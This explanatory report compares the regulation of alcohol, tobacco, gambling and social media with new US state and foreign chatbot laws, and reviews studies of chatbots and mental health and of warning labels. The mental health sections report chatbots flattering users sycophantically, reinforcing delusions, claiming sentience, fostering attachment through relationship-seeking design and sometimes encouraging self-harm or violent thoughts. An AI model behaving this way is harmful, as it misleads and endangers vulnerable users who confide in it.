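# What the regulation of alcohol, tobacco, gambling and social media implies for conversational AI

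## The four regulated products and conversational AI

Alcohol, tobacco, gambling and social media are legal for adults, but they harm some users and sometimes other people. Governments have long tried to reduce that harm without banning the products, through measures such as licences, taxes, age limits and warning labels. Since 2025, several governments have begun to apply similar measures to conversational AI, which is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that holds open-ended conversations in natural language. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) recounts how these rules came unusually fast, after a series of suicides and other tragedies that followed long exchanges with chatbots.

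Policymakers sometimes borrow openly from older regulation when they write rules for chatbots. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on children's chatbots in October 2026, she presented it as building on the state's earlier act against addictive social media feeds (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Whether such borrowing makes sense depends on how the older rules work and how much chatbots have in common with alcohol, tobacco, gambling and social media.

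### Why states regulate these products instead of banning them

Public health researchers use the term "unhealthy commodities" for goods that attract consumers but damage the health and welfare of users and the people around them. *Attractive but Harmful Commodities* (Room, 2025) lists tobacco, alcohol, cannabis, commercial gambling, sugary drinks and ultra-processed food. Social media and chatbots are not on the list, though they fit the definition well enough. Unlike with beer, most users pay nothing, and the maker can change the product overnight after people have come to depend on it. Both differences matter for regulation.

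A product's legal status is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The United States and a dozen other countries prohibited alcohol in the two decades after 1915, and many countries restricted or outlawed commercial gambling in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. People could buy opium freely before the late nineteenth century, but international treaties have prohibited its non-medical use since the end of the First World War. Governments put almost no limits on tobacco until after 1950, yet it kills far more people than gambling does. *Public opinion on policy interventions for regulating four unhealthy commodity industries* (Reed, Buss and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for England of over 74,000 deaths a year from tobacco, over 22,000 from alcohol, and between 117 and 496 suicides from gambling.

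If people still want a banned product, illegal sellers supply it, and the state loses control over who sells it and to whom. A heavy tax can have the same effect. Room describes how, as Australian taxes rose, cigarettes became a black-market good in two states that did not license tobacco shops. One of them, Victoria, responded by introducing a licence. Revenue is another reason to keep a product legal. European empires once financed themselves partly from tobacco, alcohol and opium, and governments that can tax alcohol still prefer a tax to a legal minimum price because the tax brings in money. Most drinkers and most gamblers also come to no great harm and would resent a ban.

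The revenue argument hardly applies to chatbots, but the other arguments against a ban are probably stronger for chatbots than for alcohol. People use the same program to write a spreadsheet formula and to talk about a divorce, so a ban would remove the useful part along with the harmful one. Anyone with a good enough computer can also download a free model and run it where no regulator will see it.

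### How the four regimes work

Alcohol has the oldest controls. England first required a licence to sell it in 1552, and licensing is still the main control in most rich countries. A public authority, often local or regional, permits a shop or bar to sell alcohol, and can suspend or revoke that permission if the seller serves children or drunk customers or trades outside the permitted hours. In the United States, the states have done most of this licensing since national Prohibition ended in 1933. Excise taxes are the other major control, and work by raising the price. Governments also set a minimum age and limit advertising to some extent. A few, including Scotland and Wales, set a minimum price per unit of alcohol, and Room judges that this has reduced drinking.

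Tobacco control is younger and now goes further. Its main measures are high taxes, a minimum age and tight limits on advertising. The US Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets in 1965, and in 2009 it gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate the product itself. Most countries have joined the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a 2003 World Health Organization treaty that obliges governments to protect health policy from the influence of tobacco companies. Reed and colleagues contrast this with British policy on alcohol and gambling, where the government still treats the industry as a legitimate partner. They credit regulation, taxes and bans with several decades of falling smoking rates.

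Gambling became a large legal industry only from the 1960s, and governments regulate it mainly by licensing operators. In Great Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 created a national regulator, the Gambling Commission. A company needs a licence from the Commission to take bets from British customers. The Commission attaches conditions to the licence and can fine a company that breaks them, or suspend or revoke its licence. US states license casinos, and many have also licensed sports betting since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. Unlike an ordinary prohibition, a licence puts the burden on the firm, which must keep meeting the conditions to keep its right to trade. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the firm injured a particular customer.

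Gambling regulation is weakest online. A bet involves no physical delivery, so a company on an island with few rules can serve customers anywhere. Australia's communications regulator tells internet providers to block offshore gambling sites, and it listed 995 of them between November 2019 and June 2024. Room reports that the blocking has substantially limited Australians' offshore gambling but has not ended it.

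For most of its history, social media had few rules of its own. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), reports that American states began to pass laws specifically about social media only within the last three years and that Congress has passed none. The European Union has a broad law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act of 2022, and Britain has the Online Safety Act of 2023. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025. The main measures are age limits and design rules, along with lawsuits in the United States. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's newest law, signed in September 2026, requires companies either to drop features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for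 users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms.

JCOTS attributes the late start of regulation partly to a shortage of evidence. Good studies take years, and the companies hold the data that researchers need. In the meantime, governments relied on companies' voluntary promises, which JCOTS considers largely ineffective. It expects the same problem with chatbots, so it recommends legislating before the science is settled.

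### Assistants, companions and the people who confide in them

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot for many tasks, which some people also use for emotional support. An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot whose maker designs or markets it to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Fraser and colleagues report that companions typically add a persistent personality, expressions of affection, memory for personal details, often a customisable avatar, and in some products romantic or sexual interaction. Both kinds generally run on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to generate plausible replies.

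Assistants have far more users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT, and about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of all adults, or more than 25 million people, used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. The share using them for emotional support was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

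Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, and 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reported a figure of almost one in five adolescents. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found a much higher share when it surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). That wording could include the 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right after a chemistry test, which many teenagers would not call emotional support. Together,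 the surveys suggest that somewhere between an eighth and a fifth of American teenagers seek what they would call emotional help from chatbots, and that many more do something like it in passing.

Most of these conversations seem to take place on general-purpose assistants. JCOTS cites a British government survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship, and another in which British teenagers named ChatGPT as their preferred "companion". In the United States, 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports a figure far above that 9%, probably because many respondents counted general-purpose assistants as companions.

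JCOTS concludes from this that policy should not distinguish between companions and assistants, since the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that both share. This is a convincing argument for covering both in a law, but a weaker one for regulating them equally strictly, because JCOTS also reports that companions handled simulated teenage crises much worse than assistants did.

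### The first chatbot laws

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve American states that had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. JCOTS counts sixteen chatbot laws signed in 2026 alone, apparently because it includes narrower statutes, such as those on therapy bots. The twelve states' laws differ most in which products they cover. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, find three definitions. A broad one covers any public chatbot that mainly simulates human conversation. A functional one covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, whatever their purpose. A narrow one covers only chatbots designed to simulate a lasting relationship.

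| State | In force from | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Narrow |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Functional |
| Hawaii | On signature, summer 2026 | Narrow |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Broad |
| Connecticut | 1 January 2027 | Functional |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Narrow |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Narrow |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Functional |
| Georgia | 1 July 2027 | Narrow |
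| Idaho | 1 July 2027 | Broad |
| Iowa | 1 July 2027 | Broad |
| Nebraska | 1 July 2027 | Broad |

The functional definition probably takes in ChatGPT. The narrow one may not, because it requires, among other things, that the chatbot ask emotional questions unprompted. Five states may therefore have written laws that miss the products on which most emotional-support conversations happen. (Tobey and colleagues read Connecticut's wording as broad, so lawyers do not fully agree on the sorting.)

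Four kinds of duty recur across the twelve laws. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a crisis protocol, which is a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation. Ten add special protection for minors, and several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

Two of the earliest states have already gone further. California's September 2026 law adds time limits for minors, alerts to parents and independent audits. From 1 January 2027, New York's October law forbids a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, including flattery and claims to have emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York law brings the number of states with special protection for minors to eleven.

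None of these rules amounts to a gambling-style licence. The crisis protocol comes closest, since the laws usually make it a precondition for offering a chatbot in the state. But enforcement comes only after a violation. In nine states only the attorney general can sue, while California, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue. New York's new law allows a chatbot to be shut down, which resembles revoking a licence, but the attorney general has to go to court first.

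Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. A December 2025 presidential order discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS cites that exception as a reason several states focused on minors.

Other governments have taken different routes. According to Fraser and colleagues, the EU's AI Act treats companion chatbots as low-risk and imposes only basic transparency duties on them. Australia's eSafety Commissioner oversees an enforceable industry code under the country's Online Safety Act. Fraser and colleagues rate the code as strong on age gates, content controls and accountability, but say it should do more about unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act predates most of the concern about chatbots, but the regulator Ofcom explained in November 2024 that it covers some of them, such as those that let users share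 generated content with one another. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality, which would require providers to intervene when users show signs of dependence or extreme distress.

### Four questions for a borrowed measure

A rule that worked on cigarettes will work on chatbots only if the reason it worked holds for chatbots too, so the comparison should start with the cause of the harm. Much of the harm from alcohol depends on the substance and the dose. For chatbots, JCOTS points to design features, such as sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy) and tricks that prolong a conversation, but it concedes that nobody has yet shown a general causal link. Some users were already in distress before they started talking to a chatbot.

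A regulatory measure may change the price, what buyers know, the seller's incentives or the product itself, and it helps only if that change affects the cause of the harm. A minimum price reduces drinking because drinkers pay by the unit, but the same rule would do nothing about a free chatbot.

A measure also works only if someone can enforce it. Offshore gambling shows how digital products can escape national rules, and vague drafting makes enforcement harder. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". JCOTS says that state attorneys general are often short of resources, and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

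Regulation can also harm people who benefit from a product. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that California's social media law would in effect ban under-16s and cut them off from information they need. The harm is harder to estimate for chatbots. Small, short studies have found less loneliness and anxiety among some users, and teenagers describe chatbots as a place to talk without fear of judgement. A lonely person who loses access to a chatbot may therefore lose a source of help, whereas a drinker who buys less mostly gives up a pleasure.

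## What is known about conversational AI and mental health

Clinicians and researchers suspect that chatbots harm some users by encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions, fostering emotional dependence, and taking the place of friends or professional care. The evidence is weakest for the most serious harms, suicide and psychosis, and comes mostly from case reports and from people who came forward because something had gone wrong. The randomised trials measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness and attachment. Chatbots also help some people, at least for a while.

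### How many users are in distress

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

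Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applies these rates to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month. For suicidal planning, this gives 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

That is a good reason to care how ChatGPT responds to them, but it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Some people in any large population are planning suicide, and many of the 1.2 million presumably felt that way before they opened the program. To measure ChatGPT's effect, a researcher would need to know how many of the same 800 million people would have been suicidal that week without it. OpenAI's figure is compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change in the total. If the number without ChatGPT were 1.1 million, ChatGPT would have added 100,000 cases, and if it were 1.3 million, ChatGPT would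 have prevented 100,000.

The count is also rough, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. When real cases are rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose that 0.10% of users wrote about suicidal plans and OpenAI's system caught all of them, but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of everyone else. The reported rate would be 0.15%, and a third of the users counted would have been flagged wrongly.

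### Self-harm

The proposed explanation for how chatbots could contribute to self-harm starts with their training. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like answers that agree with them. A chatbot trained this way may agree with a user who expresses despair, and its safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 of the messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. Many of the 19 came from a support group for such users, so these logs can't be used to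 estimate how common such replies are among chatbot users in general.

Several families have also alleged in court that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Better evidence will be hard to get, because no ethics committee would approve a trial that exposed suicidal people to chatbots encouraging suicide, and suicide is rare enough that an observational study would need an enormous sample. Researchers would also have to count any suicides that chatbots prevented.

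### Delusions

A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence does not shift. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that chatbots contribute to delusions when a vulnerable person uses one intensively. The chatbot agrees with a strange idea and may invent facts that support it. The user grows more confident and puts a stronger version to the chatbot, which agrees again. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this loop mathematically and finds that sycophancy can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. The model makes the mechanism credible but can't show how often it affects real people.

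The chat logs fit this account. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. But they excluded logs without signs of delusion, so we can't tell from this sample whether chatbots flatter contented users just as much.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients. The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most often by strengthening a delusion, and 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. These counts cannot be used to estimate rates, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks the true number of harmed patients is much higher.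 He accepts that the records cannot prove causation, but considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

Individual cases show why causation is hard to establish. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had triggered the episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. His illness may have led him to the chatbot, which may then have made the illness harder to treat. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* also points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of the day into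 their delusions for over a century.

Chatbots probably make some existing delusions worse. It is not known whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis.

### Emotional dependence

People sometimes keep wanting something after they have stopped enjoying it much, and psychologists regard this gap between "wanting" and "liking" as a route to dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether friendly chatbots create such a gap. The researchers, mostly at Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions,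 which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Those with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 people who received a warm version instead of a cold one. This rose to one extra person for every 11 when a warm version was combined with conversations about personal and emotional subjects.

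This is the best evidence yet that a chatbot's design can foster attachment. But sadness at the end of a conversation is far from addiction, and the one-in-23 figure has only modest statistical support (p = 0.025, one-sided test). Attachment was also highest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest, whereas larger doses of an addictive drug usually cause more dependence. That is not entirely reassuring, because the typical model released in 2025 was moderately warm.

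Studies of online forums describe more serious trouble among a far less typical group of users. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used an AI model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and their AI companions. The companion acted as a friend in 36% of the interactions and a romantic partner in 31%, with smaller shares for coaches, guardians, therapists and other roles. They also looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, such as use of the chatbot to change one's mood and damage to work and relationships.

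Chatbots acting as romantic partners were often associated with mood change (38% of interactions) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with those acting as coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). Agarwal and colleagues suggest stricter rules for high-risk roles, such as romantic companions, but their figures on disruption give little support for singling out that role. The figures support few other conclusions, because people with extreme experiences are more likely to post, an AI model inferred the signs from what they wrote, and a change of mood is not necessarily a sign of harm, since people also listen to music for that effect.

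In Reddit posts about Character.AI, teenagers report lost sleep, falling grades and strained friendships. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) read 318 such posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so they were almost bound to get a sample of teenagers with a problem. The posts are useful for learning what that problem feels like.

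At least one experiment suggests otherwise. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Less contact with other people

Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends, and a chatbot that is always patient and available may make friends seem like hard work. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known trial of these effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to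 personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

The assigned conditions made little difference. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Across all groups, loneliness fell a little over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

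Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, which is the finding that attracts most attention. But Fang and colleagues let participants choose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, and someone having a bad month may well have talked more.

A more telling result from the same trial is that personal conversations with an AI changed whom people said they would prefer to confide in. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that among people assigned to these conversations, the preference for discussing personal problems with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among people assigned to non-personal topics. Topics were assigned at random, so the difference can't be explained by people choosing personal conversations because they were having a bad month. These are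 stated preferences, though, and people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still turn to a friend or relative.

Longer studies follow people who chose to use chatbots, and their results are small and mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use went with less time among other people and lower well-being. By this route, a user who started one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The follow-up survey measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being at the same time, so the study can't show which changed first.

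*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their connection. Loneliness therefore seems to lead people to chatbots, and there is weaker evidence that chatbots then add to it.

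Isolated people may be the most exposed. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from AI companions. There is hardly any evidence that chatbots displace professional care. The worry is reasonable, since a person may put off seeing a doctor after a comforting chat, but many people who confide in chatbots already had little access to care.

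### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot made for treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, with American adults who had depression, anxiety or eating disorders. According to Moore and colleagues, users' symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. This comparison accounts for symptoms improving with time, but not for the effect of receiving attention or expecting to get better. Østergaard says he is "not impressed" by the trials of chatbot therapy so far. Even so, Therabot produced a real benefit in people who were unwell, and the trials that found no benefit mostly recruited people without a diagnosis, who had less room to improve.

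Results for ordinary companion chatbots depend on when researchers question users. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days less lonely than a control group. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it may have left out people who found the chatbot useless. In another experiment from the same paper, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did.

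A two-week trial with 296 first-year students was less encouraging. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned each student to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely at the end. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around 9%. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after using it.

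These findings fit together if chatbots comfort people briefly without changing how lonely they are in general. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm chatbots lifted people's mood right after a conversation but made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being after four weeks. The 183-person trial also found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

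Brief comfort can still matter a great deal to someone awake and anxious at night, and it may matter most to people whom these trials barely included. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student study, suggests that isolated elderly people might gain more than students, who have plenty of company. Fang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide.

### How the proof compares with other products

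The associations between chatbot use and well-being are so small that a hidden cause with a modest effect, such as a recent break-up, could produce them. The association between smoking and lung cancer was much larger. When the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop the disease. Nobody had run a trial, but the evidence was convincing because the effect was large, grew with the number of cigarettes smoked, fell after people quit, and appeared in study after study. A hidden cause would have needed an equally large effect to explain it.

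Since 2013, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual has classed gambling disorder with the addictions, and the diagnosis requires that gambling is damaging the person's life. Gambling clearly plays a part in that damage, since nobody can have gambling losses without gambling. The dispute is over how much blame belongs to the product and how much to the gambler's other troubles. It is far from settled, as the wide range of estimates for gambling-related suicides in England suggests. Heavy chatbot use has no agreed diagnosis, and it rarely causes harm that is as easy to count as a debt.

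Social media is the closest match to conversational AI. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that research had not established an effect on the health of adolescents as a whole. That year the Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for children. Both statements were fair, because the average effects looked small, distressed teenagers may simply use social media more, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few. The evidence on chatbots has the same weaknesses and comes from a much shorter period of research.

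Chatbots should in some ways be easier to study than social media. A teenager who quits Instagram may feel worse because all her friends are still on it, so a trial in which individuals quit can miss what would happen if everyone did. A chatbot conversation involves one person and leaves a full transcript, which researchers could analyse if companies gave them access.

But chatbots change quickly. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o. By October 2025, clinicians working with OpenAI judged that GPT-4o's successor gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations about mental health. A year-long study of chatbot users may therefore cover several quite different products, and its results may describe versions that no longer exist.

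### Which rules need proof of causation

A lawsuit over an injury needs the most evidence. The person suing generally has to show that the product probably caused the injury, and a survey of other users won't settle that. Chat logs might, since they can record what the chatbot told someone and what the person did next. A court could therefore find that a chatbot caused one person's injury while researchers still disagree about how chatbots affect the average user.

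Some public measures also depend on evidence that chatbots cause harm. A label saying that chatbots cause depression would need research to support it, and a tax proportional to the harm would require an estimate of its size. Neither is possible on present evidence. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine does not need such evidence, because it only has to be true. A state can also forbid a chatbot to pose as a licensed therapist without showing that anyone was harmed, because the claim is false.

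The case for crisis protocols doesn't depend on proof of causation either, because a person who is planning suicide needs help whatever the reason. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is enough to justify a duty to respond well, though it isn't evidence that ChatGPT harms people.

Age limits and bans require an intermediate level of evidence. Legislatures often act on a plausible risk before the science is settled, especially for children. But these measures also remove any benefits of a chatbot, so they require some evidence that users would be better off without it. The trials so far don't provide that evidence.

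*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Rules on design depend on the second comparison. Hardly any studies have compared long-term use with no chatbot at all, but Kirk and colleagues compared designs and found that warmer versions created more attachment with no lasting benefit to mental health. Regulators therefore have better evidence for restricting chatbots' relationship-seeking behaviour than for keeping adults away from chatbots. Such a restriction would also have to cover general-purpose assistants, as Shi and colleagues argue, because people's preferences shifted towards AI after a month with ordinary ChatGPT.

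## Warning labels and disclosures

A government that requires a warning label leaves the product on sale unchanged and relies on buyers to protect themselves once they know the risk. Labels cost the state little and take nothing away from anyone, so legislators tend to try them early. The twelve state companion-chatbot laws require a notice that only identifies the product as an AI, whereas a warning, like the cancer message on a cigarette packet, describes what the product may do to the user.

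### How a label is supposed to work

A label changes behaviour only if the buyer notices it, understands it, believes it, remembers it when choosing and acts on it. If 70% of the buyers who reached each of these five steps got through it, only about 17% (0.7⁵) of all buyers would change their behaviour.

Sellers control whether buyers notice a label, and they often have reason to hide it. British online gambling companies must publish warnings about the odds. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) found in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels* that most operators worded these warnings confusingly, set them in small type and put them on obscure help screens.

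Buyers often don't understand a label because it requires knowledge they lack. Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption*, cite a survey of Canadian liquor-store customers in which fewer than a third had heard of the national drinking guidelines or could define a standard drink of their favourite beverage. Advice to stay below ten standard drinks a week would have meant little to those who couldn't define one.

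Getting people to believe a warning is harder, because they can accept that a risk exists and still doubt that it applies to them. A disclaimer can even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people in which some took a notice that AI information "may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. The survey is too small to show how common that reaction is.

People forget warnings, and they stop noticing a message that never changes. Even those who remember a warning may keep using the product because they are addicted or have nothing better to do.

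### Tobacco warnings and plain packs

Researchers have studied cigarette warnings more than any others, and have mainly found that pictures work better than text. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants and found that pictorial warnings did better than text on most outcomes. Many of those outcomes, such as attention and intentions to quit, don't show whether people actually quit.

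In an American randomised trial, smokers with pictorial warnings on their packs were more likely to try to quit than those with text warnings, according to *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review of 35 studies. The smokers with pictorial warnings also thought and talked more about the harms. But a later analysis found that the pictures had changed almost none of the smokers' beliefs or attitudes.

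The pictures on cigarette packs probably worked by making the danger unpleasant and hard to ignore each time smokers reached for a cigarette, rather than by informing them, since most already knew that smoking was dangerous. Most chatbot users likewise already know that they are talking to a machine. Tobacco research suggests that a label that plainly states what people already know is the kind least likely to have much effect.

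A four-country study in the same review found that both pictorial and text warnings lost some of their effect over time, though Canada's lasted better than Britain's.

Plain packaging removes the brand's colours and logos, so the packet no longer advertises the cigarettes and the warning stands out more. *Plain Packaging*, a review aimed at Middle Eastern governments, reports that the policy made smokers less willing to pay for cigarettes and led more of them to call quitting helplines. It also links the policy to lower smoking rates in Australia, Britain and Saudi Arabia. The effect on smoking rates is hard to isolate because Australia enlarged its pictorial warnings at the same time as it introduced plain packs, and raised tobacco taxes soon afterwards.

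A chatbot's name, face, voice and affectionate manner help attract users, much as branding on a cigarette packet does. The equivalent of plain packaging would be a chatbot without a persona, which would change the product itself rather than just its labelling.

### Alcohol labels in Yukon and Ireland

The best-known test of alcohol labels took place in Whitehorse, Yukon, in northern Canada, where a single government-run shop sold almost all the alcohol that people took home. Bottles there already carried a small warning about drinking in pregnancy. In November 2017 researchers began replacing it with large, colourful labels. They had designed three: one with the message that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer, one with the national drinking guidelines, and one showing how many standard drinks the container held.

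The cancer label had been in use for a month when labelling stopped on 19 December, after Canadian alcohol industry bodies complained that the labels defamed their products. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review of the field, reports that the industry also argued that Yukon had no authority to require the labels and that they violated manufacturers' freedom of expression. According to the review, none of these claims had legal merit. The threat of legal action was still enough to stop the labelling. *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry*, by the researchers who ran the experiment, reports that the territorial government agreed in February 2018 to let it resume. The guideline labels returned in April and the standard-drink labels followed in May, but the cancer label never came back.

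Zhao and colleagues compared alcohol sales in Whitehorse in the 28 months before the new labels were introduced with sales in the 14 months after. The controls were neighbouring areas that kept their old labels. Alcohol sales per person in Whitehorse fell by 6.31% while the new labels were in use. Sales of labelled products fell by 6.59%, while sales of the few unlabelled products rose by 6.91%. This suggests that the labels contributed to the decline, since a general fall in drinking should have reduced sales of both.

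But the experiment can't show that the cancer warning caused the fall, because that warning was put on new stock for only one month. Sales also fell further, to about 10% below the expected level, after the experiment ended and the pregnancy labels returned. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative effect of varied, prominent messages, but something else could equally have been reducing drinking in one small city.

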